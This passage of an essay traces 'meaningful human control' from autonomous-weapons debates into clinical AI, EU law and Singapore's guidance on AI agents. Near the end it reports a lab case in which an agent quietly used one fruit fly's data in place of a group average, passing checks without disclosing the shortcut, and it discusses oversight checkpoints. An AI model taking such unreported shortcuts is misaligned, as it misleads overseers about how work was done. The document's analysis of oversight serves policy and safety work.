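Every part of Horowitz and Scharre's definition is specific to weapons. It requires operators to have enough information to judge that an attack is lawful, and the law of war determines what that information is. Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels concern the selection and attack of targets, and their default rule assumes a treaty under which states agree on exceptions. The three roles could apply elsewhere, but the levels would need rewriting. Roff's later account relies on military chains of command, in which people know who may authorise what. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* combines many of the earlier proposals into one framework for autonomous weapons, and one of its main headings is "weaponeering".

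Article 36's elements are only partly specific to weapons. Roff and Moyes first stated them for technology in general, and the words "predictable, reliable and transparent" don't refer to force. They allowed "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, and said that another system, not only a human, might intervene in time. They added the demand for a fresh human judgement on each attack only when they turned to weapons. Without that demand, the elements are easy to apply to other technologies and also much easier to satisfy.

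Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intended tracking and tracing to apply to any autonomous system, and used self-driving cars as their first civilian example. Davidovic's purposes and the four design properties are equally general. Because these accounts are so general, they don't specify the details that the law of war supplies for weapons. For a car, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that the relevant reasons include all the traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not an individual driver's unusual interpretation of them. A healthcare robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than one that serves customers in a shop. In each new setting, someone has to decide which reasons are relevant, how reliably the system must respond to them, and which people must understand it.

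## How the phrase moved from weapons talks to hospitals and AI agents

Writers on medicine took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the weapons debate. Some cited the debate itself, others cited the philosophers who had generalised from it, and at least one had worked on both subjects. How the phrase entered policy on AI agents is much less well documented.

Shared wording alone is weak evidence that one field borrowed the phrase from another, because officials attach "meaningful" to consent, consultation, review and much else. A citation, a distinctive sentence that appears in several places, or an author who published in both fields is better evidence.

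### Philosophers, engineers and European ethics bodies

The phrase became usable outside weapons talks in 2018, when Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied tracking and tracing to autonomous systems of every kind. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023), a systematic review of the phrase's use in medicine, takes from their paper the point that a person can be in the loop, and even help cause the outcome, without having the control that responsibility requires. This point does not depend on the system being a weapon, so a reader in a hospital could adopt it unchanged.

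According to the paper, humans, "not computers and their algorithms", should ultimately remain in control of the relevant decisions and so be morally responsible for them. Hille and colleagues found other authors using exactly the same words, citing a 2019 article on the grand challenges of human-computer interaction. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, took a very similar position. Hille and colleagues quote a 2019 article on AI in healthcare management, which reports that the group required "meaningful human control" so that people would stay morally responsible and "ultimately remain in control". The wording looks too close for coincidence, but it doesn't establish who borrowed from whom.

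Engineers took up the phrase a little earlier and kept its use closer to weapons. In 2017 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, published *Ethically Aligned Design*, which recommended ways to ensure meaningful human control of weapons systems. It called for automated weapons that keep audit trails and behave predictably, learning systems that explain their reasoning to operators, and clearly identifiable operators. It also called for the technology's makers to understand the implications of their work, and for professional codes of ethics to cover systems intended to cause harm.

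Hille and colleagues present this list as a more specific version of tracking and tracing. It is doubtful that the list developed from those ideas, because it came out the year before the philosophers' paper. An audit trail does help investigators trace an outcome back to a person, but that similarity doesn't show where the list came from. The list is at least as similar to the elements that Article 36 gave diplomats in 2016, which included predictable technology and information for the user.

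The European Parliament also used the phrase for weapons when it passed a 2018 resolution for a ban on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, according to *Outgrowing the infancy?*, a blog post by Hille, Hummel and Braun about their review. So when engineers and European legislators first took up the phrase, they still used it mostly for weapons.

### Surgical robots and clinical software

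Guglielmo Tamburrini is the clearest personal link between the work on weapons and the work on medicine. He and Amoroso developed the graded model of control over weapons. In 2019 he, Fanny Ficuciello and colleagues published *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, one of the few health papers that Hille and colleagues credit with developing the idea in detail.

As in the weapons model, the form of control depends on what the machine does by itself. Some surgical robots only follow commands, so the surgeon controls them directly. A more autonomous robot may generate several strategies, and the surgeon selects one and monitors the robot. On the scale that Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted from Sharkey, the corresponding weapon's program suggests several targets and leaves the choice to a human. Ficuciello and colleagues also used "meaningful" much as Article 36 had. For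 them, meaningful control excludes a "perfunctory validation" of the robot's actions by someone who lacks the time or grounds for an informed judgement.

Other parts of the paper have no military counterpart. A patient has to consent to surgery, so Ficuciello and colleagues asked how much the patient should hear about the robot, especially the surgeon's power to override it. This information matters most when a robot is new and nobody has reliable statistics on how it will behave. They also divided the duties of control among doctors, hospitals, insurers, engineers, manufacturers and others, according to their competence and role. A surgeon who failed to exercise control properly might be responsible for damage the robot caused, but might rebut the charge by showing that they had carried out their control duties.

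Ficuciello and colleagues allowed an exception for some emergencies, in which the patient's good may require people to give up meaningful human control and let the surgical robot act alone. Amoroso and Tamburrini's weapons model also relaxes control for systems that only defend against incoming shells and missiles, though a human still supervises them. The surgical exception goes further, but it is easier to defend in one respect, because the robot's errors endanger the same patient it is being used to save.

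In 2020 Matthias Braun, Patrik Hummel, Susanne Beck and colleagues published a primer on the ethics of AI-based decision support in the clinic. Such software makes a recommendation and a clinician decides, so the worry is that the clinician's decision may become a formality. According to Hille and colleagues, the primer would keep the decision with humans and rely partly on validating and certifying the software. Braun and colleagues also wanted concrete ways for individuals to exercise control, and suggested treating patients as "comanagers" of their data and of the processes that use it. Giving some control to the person affected by the decision was a substantial change from the weapons debate, where control belongs to the side that attacks.

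Other researchers then borrowed the idea for healthcare technology. Dylan Cawthorne argued in 2020 that designers of healthcare drones could reasonably assure responsibility by building both the philosophers' conditions into the specifications. In 2021 Jasper van der Waa and colleagues, who studied triage decisions by teams of humans and software agents, explicitly traced the phrase to the debate on lethal autonomous weapons and the fear that nobody would answer for war crimes. The same year, Marco Almada and Juliano Maranhão wrote that when an app diagnoses COVID-19 from a person's voice, a human, ideally a health professional, should be able to analyse the factors behind the app's decision and then override it or refer the case to a specialist.

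### Doctors' argument against autonomous weapons

Some doctors argued in the other direction, from clinical experience to weapons. In *Lethal autonomous weapons*, published in the medical journal BMJ in March 2019, Javorsky and colleagues urged health professionals to join the campaign for a ban. Doctors had helped to secure earlier weapons bans, most recently the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and their knowledge of what war does to human health gave them authority with governments.

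Javorsky and colleagues added that doctors understand the risks of automated decisions better than most people. Doctors had learned from clinical AI the value of human decision-makers who notice ambiguity, anomalies, weak data and context. The American Medical Association had adopted the term "augmented" intelligence in June 2018 to express this. Javorsky and colleagues asked how anyone could justify letting an algorithm replace human judgement in decisions to kill if doctors insist that it can't replace a human in treating patients.

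The argument is persuasive as a demand for consistency, since few people would want weaker safeguards for killing than for treatment. It is less useful for judging how well human control works, because Javorsky and colleagues give no figures on how often clinicians catch a system's mistakes. Anyone who doubts the medical premise would have no reason to accept the military conclusion. They also use "meaningful human control" only for weapons and adopt the American Medical Association's term for medicine, which suggests that in 2019 the phrase was not yet the obvious choice for doctors.

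### A review of 42 health records

Hille and colleagues studied what the phrase had come to mean in health. They searched five databases for work published up to 27 September 2021 that contained the exact phrase and a health-related word, and found 583 records. Removing duplicates, inaccessible items and anything not in English or German left 398. Of these, 39 dealt with health and used the phrase in the text. Three more came from a collection of 84 AI ethics guidelines that Anna Jobin and colleagues had assembled.

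The resulting 42 records dated from 2016 to 2021, more than 80 per cent of them from 2019 or later. Hille and colleagues marked 168 passages that used the phrase and coded each one for what it specified about control, which in most cases was very little. A second person checked the codes.

| What a passage could specify | Most frequent answers (number of passages) | Unspecified, out of 168 |
|---|---|---|
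| Purpose of control | Alignment with ethical or legal norms (23), attribution of responsibility (22) | 124 |
| Who makes control possible | Designers (19), legislative authorities (6), researchers (4) | Between 103 and 161 |
| Who exercises control | Clinicians (25), patients (5), designers (4) | Between 103 and 161 |
| When control takes place | Looking ahead (12), continuously (8), looking back (3) | 146 |
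| Form of control | Exercising it (29), monitoring (19) | Between 103 and 161 |
| Who checks that control exists | Executive authorities (2) | Between 103 and 161 |
| Attitude to the requirement | Affirmative (59), critical (6) | 103 |

Nearly three-quarters of the passages gave no purpose for human control, 87 per cent did not specify when it should happen, and well over half did not specify who should have it. When authors did name people, they usually said designers should make control possible and clinicians should exercise it. Almost nobody considered who would check afterwards whether anyone had been in control.

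Only 8 of the 42 records mentioned the philosophers' conditions, tracking and tracing, although authors who discussed conditions agreed that these two were central. Some of the eight reduced tracing to the presence of a responsible human somewhere in the system's history, leaving out the requirement that this person have a proper moral understanding of what the system does. Thirteen passages named a condition that the weapons accounts lack, "informedness", which mainly concerned what patients need to know before they consent.

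Only six passages criticised the requirement. One came from the surgical robot paper, which makes an exception for emergencies. Another criticised the phrase as undefined, but it was describing states' discussions of life-and-death decisions and robot armies. Some of the 59 affirmative passages are also about weapons, including the IEEE's endorsement, which the review quotes as an example, so they show little about support for the idea in hospitals.

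Just 14 of the 42 records also supplied at least two-thirds of the 168 passages. The other 28 devoted only one or two paragraphs each to the subject, so they can have supplied at most 56. And because the search required the exact phrase, it would have missed anyone who discussed the same problem as "human oversight" or "clinical supervision". The review is good evidence that health writers used this phrase loosely, but it can't show that medicine had no worked-out ideas about supervising software.

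One of two dangers Hille and colleagues identify is the "theoretical gap", where people treat meaningful human control as a finished concept although it is still open to interpretation in health. They think the concept may be more settled for weapons. Medical decisions involve more people, with more varied legal and moral claims, and the individual patient's preferences matter in a way that has no equivalent in war. References to dignity or beneficence remain vague until somebody connects them to a particular use, such as triage or surgery.

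The other danger is the "labelling gap", in which an organisation justifies using a system merely by pointing out that it is under meaningful human control. In their blog post, Hille and colleagues call this "MHC-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. A system can be under control and still be wrong to use, as when a commander knowingly launches an unlawful attack with a well-understood weapon.

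The proposed remedy divides the subject into three kinds of action. *Enabling* control covers what designers, legislators and researchers do to make control possible, including deciding what it is for. *Enacting* control covers who exercises it, when and how, and what might get in their way. *Evaluating* control means checking whether it existed and served its purpose. The three run in cycles, so a hospital that finds its clinicians could not realistically override a system would go back and change the design or the staffing.

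This scheme makes the omissions in the table easier to see, especially the missing evaluators, but it does not determine how much control is enough. For that, Hille and colleagues use existing standards in medicine, including its liability rules, established procedures and professional ethics. These set minimum requirements for control that patients, relatives and staff can already claim as rights.

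On the standard view, a clinician can be responsible for an outcome only if there was meaningful human control. Hille and colleagues found a second relation between control and responsibility in the surgical robot paper, where the clinician has a prior responsibility to make sure that control exists. A surgeon who let it lapse could not then use the lack of control as an excuse.

### Five requirements for clinical AI

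*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, June 2026), by bioethicists at the Lithuanian University of Health Sciences, is the most detailed recent attempt to define meaningful human control in medicine. It takes the term from the 2018 philosophical paper, adopts the division into enabling, enacting and evaluating, and gives the term a basis in medical ethics.

That basis is the work of Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma, who held that medicine has an "internal morality" derived from its purpose, the good of the sick person. Pellegrino thought that a clinician must answer three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI can help a great deal with diagnosis and with listing treatments. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that deciding what should be done takes practical wisdom, because it means combining the evidence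 with the patient's values and circumstances. They see the clinician as a "moral interpreter" between the software and the patient, and meaningful human control as the set of institutional conditions that let the clinician do this work. It has five requirements:

- **Primacy of clinical judgement.** Clinicians can set aside a recommendation that conflicts with the patient's values, the context or their own assessment. A risk score counts as evidence and does not settle the matter.
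- **Prohibition of forced automation.** Departing from the software's output must be as easy as accepting it. An image-reading program fails this requirement if it moves on automatically when a radiologist agrees but demands a written reason when they disagree.
- **Traceability and explainability.** Clinicians must know enough to judge whether an output fits the patient in front of them. For an opaque image classifier, this means at least its measured performance, its known failures and the populations on which its makers trained it.
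- **Transparency towards patients.** Patients should know when clinicians use AI in their care, what it is for and what its risks and limits are.
- **Retaining clinical authority.** The hospital decides which tools to provide, and the clinician decides which of them to use in a given case. A patient's right to refuse treatment does not extend to vetoing the clinician's tools.

If one of these conflicts with an institutional or technical demand, such as a throughput target, the demand must give way whenever it would undermine the clinician's moral agency. But Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that declining to use a tool of proven accuracy without justification would be a professional failure. Clinicians have a duty to consult the tool, and they still have to judge what its output means for the patient.

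The requirements partly close the theoretical gap by giving control a purpose specific to medicine, somewhat as the law of war does for weapons. The ban on forced automation is probably the most useful, because a hospital can check whether its software violates it. But the requirements focus on the clinician, whereas Hille and colleagues wanted to look beyond clinicians and designers. They also give patients a smaller role than the 2020 primer did. A "comanager" of the process would presumably have some say over the tools, but the last requirement lets patients learn that a tool is in use without giving them a right to refuse it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues derived the requirements from ethical theory and a selective reading of the literature, and they acknowledge that only experience will show whether the five are adequate.

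### "Human oversight" in European law

Legislators mostly chose a different term. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the main European law on artificial intelligence, is about "human oversight". It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and requires developers to design them so that "natural persons", meaning individual human beings, can oversee them effectively in use. As Omeljančiuk and colleagues quote and summarise the article, the person overseeing a system must be able to:

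- properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it.

The design must make these abilities possible, but this does not create a duty to use them on any particular occasion. Article 26(2) also requires the deployer, which in healthcare is usually the hospital, to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

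Much of this resembles what Article 36 and the UN experts asked for in weapons, including an informed user, the power to intervene and protection against automation bias. The resemblance does not show that the drafters of the Act borrowed from the weapons debate. Omeljančiuk and colleagues treat the two terms as names for different things. In their view, Article 14 concerns whether a system is safe to operate, which the provider and the hospital mostly determine before the patient arrives. Meaningful human control concerns whether using the system is appropriate for this patient, which only the clinician can determine, during the consultation.

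They criticize Article 14 for setting out procedures without specifying what an override is meant to protect, and for treating the overseer as any competent person rather than as a member of a profession with its own moral commitments. They also object that it makes oversight a feature of the software more than of the workplace, so a system can have a working override that staff avoid because using it takes time or requires extra tests.

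The complaint about the workplace is the strongest. A hospital could buy a fully compliant system and still leave its staff little practical freedom to disagree with it. Article 26(2) might help, because it requires overseers to have "authority", and someone who suffers for every override hardly has that. But this depends on how courts and regulators interpret the word. Resolving the other two complaints would be a lot to expect of a law that covers many sectors besides medicine. Omeljančiuk and colleagues themselves call the Act necessary but not sufficient.

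Article 14 does not apply to anyone yet. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024, and most of its rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amendment was published on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The date for a clinical tool therefore depends on which annex makes it high-risk.

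The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A developer who follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. Until the rest appear, developers have the list of abilities in Article 14 but few agreed ways to show that a system provides them.

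### The phrase in policy on AI agents

Early policy writing on AI agents used the legal term "human oversight". In *Chilling autonomy*, for example, Cihon examined how existing laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cybercrime could steer developers towards agents that allow "appropriate human oversight".

Singapore's government applied the older phrase to AI agents on 22 January 2026, when the digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched a governance framework for agents at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The ministry described the framework as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. Its launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), called on organisations to maintain "meaningful human control and oversight over agentic AI". It gave two reasons for acting: agents can change things in the world, for instance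 by making a payment or updating a customer database, and automation bias gets worse as agents become more capable.

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, released version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 20 May, having revised the framework after feedback from more than 60 companies. It offers guidance to organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Under the framework, these organisations should assess and limit the risks beforehand, make humans "meaningfully accountable", put technical controls in place and help users to act responsibly. The new version added guidance on risks from several agents working together and on ways to detect automation bias, such as tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond.

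There is little evidence that Singapore took the phrase directly from the weapons debate. IMDA's list of further reading is mostly material from technology companies, consultancies and security organisations, and includes nothing by Article 36, the UN experts or the philosophers of 2018. The framework also sorts agents by how much humans are involved, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes. This scale closely resembles those for weapons, but IMDA credits it to a work on AI agents from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University. IMDA also applies "meaningful" to accountability and oversight as readily as to control, which suggests that it was not using a fixed technical term.

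Indirect borrowing is more plausible, because by then the phrase was widely used in writing about AI and its origin had become unclear. In *Human-controllable AI*, for example, Liu and Xu (2025) credit the concept to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven in their introduction, but later say that it has no single originator and that Article 36 introduced the term in 2013. An official who read the phrase in a text like this could easily have used it without thinking of weapons.

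IMDA asks for meaningful human control but concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent work "becomes impractical at scale". Agents act so quickly that a supervisor may not be able to stop an unauthorised action before it does harm, and people who must approve a constant stream of requests tire and stop scrutinising them. IMDA therefore reserves human approval for significant checkpoints and relies on automated monitoring for much of the rest. It is not entirely clear how much human supervision IMDA still expects. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that launched with few security controls, it advises organisations not to leave the agent unsupervised for extended periods.

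IMDA's advice relies most on limits that an organisation sets in advance. IMDA wants each agent to have only the tools and data that its task requires, and prefers restrictions the agent cannot bypass over written instructions it might not follow. The UN experts' draft of December 2025 similarly limits weapons by target, area and duration. But IMDA's advice is more likely to come from the long-standing computer security rule of giving software only the access it needs than from anything diplomats wrote in Geneva.

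## What is controlled: one attack, a course of care, a chain of actions

Article 36 asked for human control over "individual attacks". That wording makes sense if each attack involves an identifiable decision that someone can control, as when a soldier sees an enemy, decides to shoot and pulls the trigger. For decades, many air strikes have not worked this way, whether or not the weapon was autonomous.

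### How many decisions go into an air strike

Merel Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, traced how NATO plans a strike. Ekelhof, then a legal researcher at VU University Amsterdam, spoke to more than fifty military practitioners and attended their courses and exercises. Before the planning starts, the North Atlantic Council, on which all member states sit, decides to intervene and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. NATO then works through six phases:

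1. The commander of the joint force turns the political goals into military objectives and sets restrictions, for instance on harm to civilians.
2. Analysts study how the enemy's systems depend on one another and propose targets. Other staff check the intelligence and the law. Advisers present each target to the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends it.
3. Specialists match a weapon or a non-lethal method to each target and estimate the harm to civilians.
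4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to air, land, sea or special forces.
5. The assigned unit plans its mission in detail and carries it out.
6. Staff assess the results, which may lead the commander to revise the objectives.

Nobody releases a weapon until the fifth phase. The phases overlap and repeat, and analysing a complicated target such as an oil refinery can take many months. A Pentagon intelligence specialist told Ekelhof that 85 to 90 per cent of targeting is intelligence work. That figure is one person's impression, not a measurement, but it fits the list above.

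On the ICRC's law and policy blog, Ekelhof describes one mission from the pilot's point of view. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. The briefing describes the compound, gives its coordinates and the expected harm to civilians, and recommends GPS-guided bombs. The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound, but will typically never see the compound itself. A computer suggests the best moment for release, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law at any point.

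The pilot is uncomfortably close to the person who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on. Ekelhof thinks one could argue either way about whether the pilot has meaningful control, since the pilot at least expects a particular effect on a known target. But the commander and the headquarters staff have already made the informed decisions that the pilot did not. Ekelhof therefore prefers to ask how the military organisation controls its critical decisions, and describes control as "distributed" across the people, and sometimes the machines, in the process.

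It is hard to say which of these acts is the decision to attack. The commander chose only the target, and the pilot, who had no say over the target, had some say over the timing. Staff may even approve a target before anyone has considered which weapon to use, so one person may choose a target weeks before another attacks it.

Software can enter this process long before a weapon does. The Pentagon set up Project Maven to label drone video automatically because its analysts could process only 10 to 15 per cent of their footage. Such a program applies no force, so most definitions of an autonomous weapon exclude it. Yet it can influence which objects analysts notice, and therefore which targets reach the commander's list. Ekelhof argues that each decision in the chain almost certainly limits the later ones. If a program mislabels a school as a barracks and nobody at headquarters notices, the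 pilot in the clouds cannot correct the error.

Some evidence suggests that control works better when it starts early. The Center for Naval Analyses, or CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, examined how international forces in Afghanistan changed their planning from 2009. One change was to establish what normal civilian activity looked like in an area before an operation. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions. CNA concluded that human control over autonomous weapons would also be most effective if exercised across the entire targeting process. The Afghan data came from ordinary operations, so they are more direct evidence for careful planning than for any claim about autonomous weapons.

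### What "an individual attack" still picks out

A weakness of distributed control is that a state can nearly always find a human decision to point to when control can lie anywhere in a long process. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, had already argued that weapons performing targeting tasks without direct human input could be lawful in many situations, provided that the state followed steps like NATO's and humans still made the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapon. This position is reasonable, but how much it permits depends on which decisions count as critical.

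Roff and Moyes would keep the individual attack as the unit for this reason. They demand a fresh human judgement on each attack because the law of war places its duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". By "attack" they mean a use of force limited enough in place and time for a commander to know its likely effects, not the moment when someone pulls a trigger. Several people can contribute to the judgement on an attack, so Ekelhof's account is a stronger objection to the picture of a lone operator than to using the attack as the unit.

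They admit that nobody has defined the limits of an attack in practical terms. One attack can include several uses of force against several objects, but it is unclear how close together these must be or how long the attack may last. An autonomous weapon makes this harder to settle because it could strike scattered objects that share only their type. The ICRC (2022) proposed limits on duration, area and scale partly to enable human judgement "in relation to a specific attack". These limits partly make up for the missing definition by keeping each attack small enough for a person to judge.

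Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, agrees with Ekelhof that selection is a gradual narrowing of candidates and not a single choice, but argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object under attack. This duty has four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and individuating the target, which means establishing the particular person or object the weapon will hit.

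Suppose a commander sends a weapon to find enemy tanks of a certain type. Before launch, staff can study the area, test the sensors and confirm that such tanks are lawful targets, but they cannot know which tank the weapon will find. Sari concludes that operators cannot complete their duty to verify the target when they activate the weapon, whereas the ICRC suggests that they must. Operators also need to know the target to judge whether harm to civilians would be proportionate, so they cannot finish that judgement at activation either. If Sari is right, either a person must remain available after launch or the machine performs part of a legal duty. The ICRC rejects delegating legal assessments to machines.

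So far this has mattered less than it might. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), militaries already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. An attack on an incoming missile has fairly clear limits. But the ICRC warns that restrictions on where these weapons are used and what they target are loosening, while swarms are being developed. The legal duty would then still apply to "an individual attack", but it would be much harder to say where one attack ended and the next began.

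### One patient, five steps

Medicine has no close equivalent of the attack. Patients consent to particular tests and treatments, which the law can treat as separate units, but a course of care is a series of judgements that different people make over weeks or years.

A hypothetical patient, a 62-year-old former smoker, has a mild cough. Her clinic uses a program that estimates each patient's risk of lung cancer from their records and flags anyone above 3 per cent. She scores 3.2, so her doctor receives an alert with the order for a scan already filled in. At the hospital, image-reading software marks a nodule in her lung and moves her scan up the radiologist's list. The radiologist finds the nodule suspicious and recommends a biopsy, and a pathologist diagnoses early cancer from the sample. Another program ranks surgery above radiotherapy, and her oncologist discusses both options with her.

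A qualified person could have refused at every step after the score. Even so, software had narrowed the choice each time:

- The score determined that she was a candidate for a scan at all.
- The alert changed the doctor's question from "what is causing this cough?" to "should she have a scan for cancer?".
- The mark on the image drew the radiologist's attention to one nodule, perhaps at the expense of a fainter one.
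- The ranking put two treatments in front of the oncologist, who might otherwise have started by asking whether to treat now or wait.

The oncologist has real authority over the treatment but cannot easily recover what the earlier steps left out. If the patient's cough came from her heart, the doctor who received the alert was best placed to notice.

Her neighbour has the same cough and scores 2.9. No alert appears, so no clinician makes a decision or has a recommendation to override. The only people who decided anything about the neighbour were those who set the cut-off for all the clinic's patients. This case is harder for meaningful human control than the first. The Lithuanian bioethicists' requirements protect a clinician's freedom to reject a recommendation, so they don't help a patient for whom the software makes none.

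Even without software, referral guidelines and triage nurses determine which patients a specialist sees, and a good risk score might identify people whom a busy doctor would have missed. Medical care is also easier to correct than a bombing raid, because doctors can repeat a scan, revise a diagnosis or stop a drug, although they can't put back a piece of lung they have removed.

### Intended use and changes approved in advance

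Medical regulators mostly control the product and leave individual decisions to clinicians. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a device, including software that counts as one, for its intended use, which is the purpose shown by the maker's labelling and other claims. A program that points out possible nodules to a radiologist has a different intended use from one that clears normal scans without a radiologist, even if both run the same model. The maker would need much stronger evidence for the program that works without a radiologist.

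A maker who significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to the FDA again. That rule suits a hip implant better than a program whose maker wants to retrain it every few months. In December 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA the power to approve a "predetermined change control plan". In the plan, the maker describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again for each one.

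A plan for the nodule program might allow the manufacturer to retrain the program on images from a new brand of scanner. The new version would have to find at least as many nodules as the old one on a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms. The plan would not let the program clear scans without a radiologist, because that would be a new intended use. The FDA in effect approves a range of future versions, somewhat as limits on area and duration let a commander approve a range of possible strikes. This works as long as someone can define an acceptable change in advance.

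The main weakness is that the FDA approves products individually, while a patient's care can involve several. The risk score, the nodule program and the treatment-ranking program could each be used as intended without anyone having tested them together. Suppose the nodule program's maker improves its sensitivity under an approved plan. More patients with tiny cancers would then reach the treatment-ranking program, which its maker tested on larger cancers. The ranking may be wrong for these patients even though both makers followed the rules. The clinic's 3 per cent cut-off may also be a local setting that no regulator has examined.

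American law exempts some clinical decision-support software from device regulation. Among other conditions, the software must let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations so that they need not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The exemption again assumes a single decision, because it treats the clinician's review as a reason not to regulate the software. That seems sensible for a reminder that two drugs interact, but it is a poor fit for any program that also determines which patients a clinician thinks about.

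### From an agent's goal to what it does

The user of an AI agent may not know in advance what decisions will come up. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) call the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". The user states a goal in ordinary language, and a language model interprets it, plans how to reach it, and revises the plan when it runs into errors or missing information. Mistakes can occur both in planning and in carrying out the plan. The user has delegated the discretion over how to do the task as well as the work itself.

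Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. For one task, the researchers had filmed fruit flies while a small light went on and off, and they asked an agent to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off. The laboratory calculates averages for each fly and then averages across the group. The agent instead used one fly with plenty of data to represent all the others. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed.

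The researchers found the substitution only when they reviewed the agent's procedure. Their verdict was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". A person who approved the goal beforehand would have been right to do so, and a person who checked the answer afterwards would probably have approved that too. The agent made the bad decision in between and never presented it to anyone as a decision. We can't tell from one case how often agents do this, but it shows how an agent can pass a check at both ends of a task.

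In place of a single point of control, Passi and Singh propose four components of oversight:

- **Knowledge.** Users understand what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and what its controls are for.
- **Observation.** They can see and interpret the intermediate steps, assumptions and tools, as well as the result.
- **Control.** They can direct the work, for instance by restricting the agent's data or forbidding certain methods.
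- **Intervention.** They can pause, redirect, reverse or stop the agent in time.

Intervention depends on the other three. In the fly task, a pause button would have been useless to someone who did not know that agents take such shortcuts or could not see which flies the agent had counted. The researchers could also have controlled the agent beforehand by supplying code that calculated an average for every fly. But a user who has to specify every step gains little from delegating the task, and the laboratory's staff disagreed about how much to specify.

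Observation is probably the hardest of the four conditions to provide. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the complete log came to 7,230 words. Few people would read all of it to check an answer that named two cities. Passi and Singh warn that users without these four conditions may be blamed for failures they could not have prevented.

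### Which steps of a coding task can be undone

If people can't review every step, it makes sense to concentrate on the irreversible ones. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a sign-up form that rejects long surnames. The agent might do the following.

| Step | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|
| Read the code and error logs | Nothing to undo, unless the agent passes on a password or customer data |
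| Look up documentation on the web | Not if the search contains confidential text |
| Edit a separate copy of the code | Yes, by restoring the earlier version |
| Run the tests | Yes in an isolated environment, but not if a test sends real emails |
| Allow longer names in the customer database | Yes, until someone enters a long name that the old limit would cut short |
| Delete the records of failed sign-ups | Only from a backup |
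| Put the new version on the live website | The code, yes, but not what customers did in the meantime |
| Email the affected customers | No |

Only the email is always irreversible. The other answers depend on where the agent is working, what data it can reach and how much time has passed. A list of dangerous commands would therefore miss some of the risk, because the same command can be harmless in a test environment and permanent on the live site. Singapore's IMDA notes that a change that is easy to reverse in a database may be hard to reverse in practice if it has already led to a contract or a sale.

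### Limits and checkpoints in Singapore's framework

IMDA's framework replaces the single decision with two kinds of control: limits on an agent's tools and permissions, and approval checkpoints for risky actions that those limits still allow. At a checkpoint, the agent must stop until a person permits the next action. IMDA suggests checkpoints for:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law;
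- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- anything else the user specifies, such as purchases above a certain price.

A request for approval should be short and make the risk clear. Letting the person edit an agent's plan may be more useful than only letting them accept or refuse it. If no supervisor is reachable, the system should deny the action by default.

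The Chinese technology company Tencent supplied IMDA with a worked example, its coding agent CodeBuddy. By default, CodeBuddy can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, which lasts for the session. It also needs approval to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), and that approval is permanent for the project or command. Web requests need approval too, and external tools have separate rules to allow, ask or deny. Users can loosen the settings for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to live systems. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, and its monitoring can require fresh approval if a previously approved command looks suspicious.

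Lasting approvals spare engineers from answering the same question repeatedly. But these defaults are mostly based on the type of tool rather than the harm an action could cause. In the surname task, running the tests, changing the database and updating the website could all be shell commands. If an engineer permanently approves the command that updates the website, the agent may be able to run it again after a very different set of edits.

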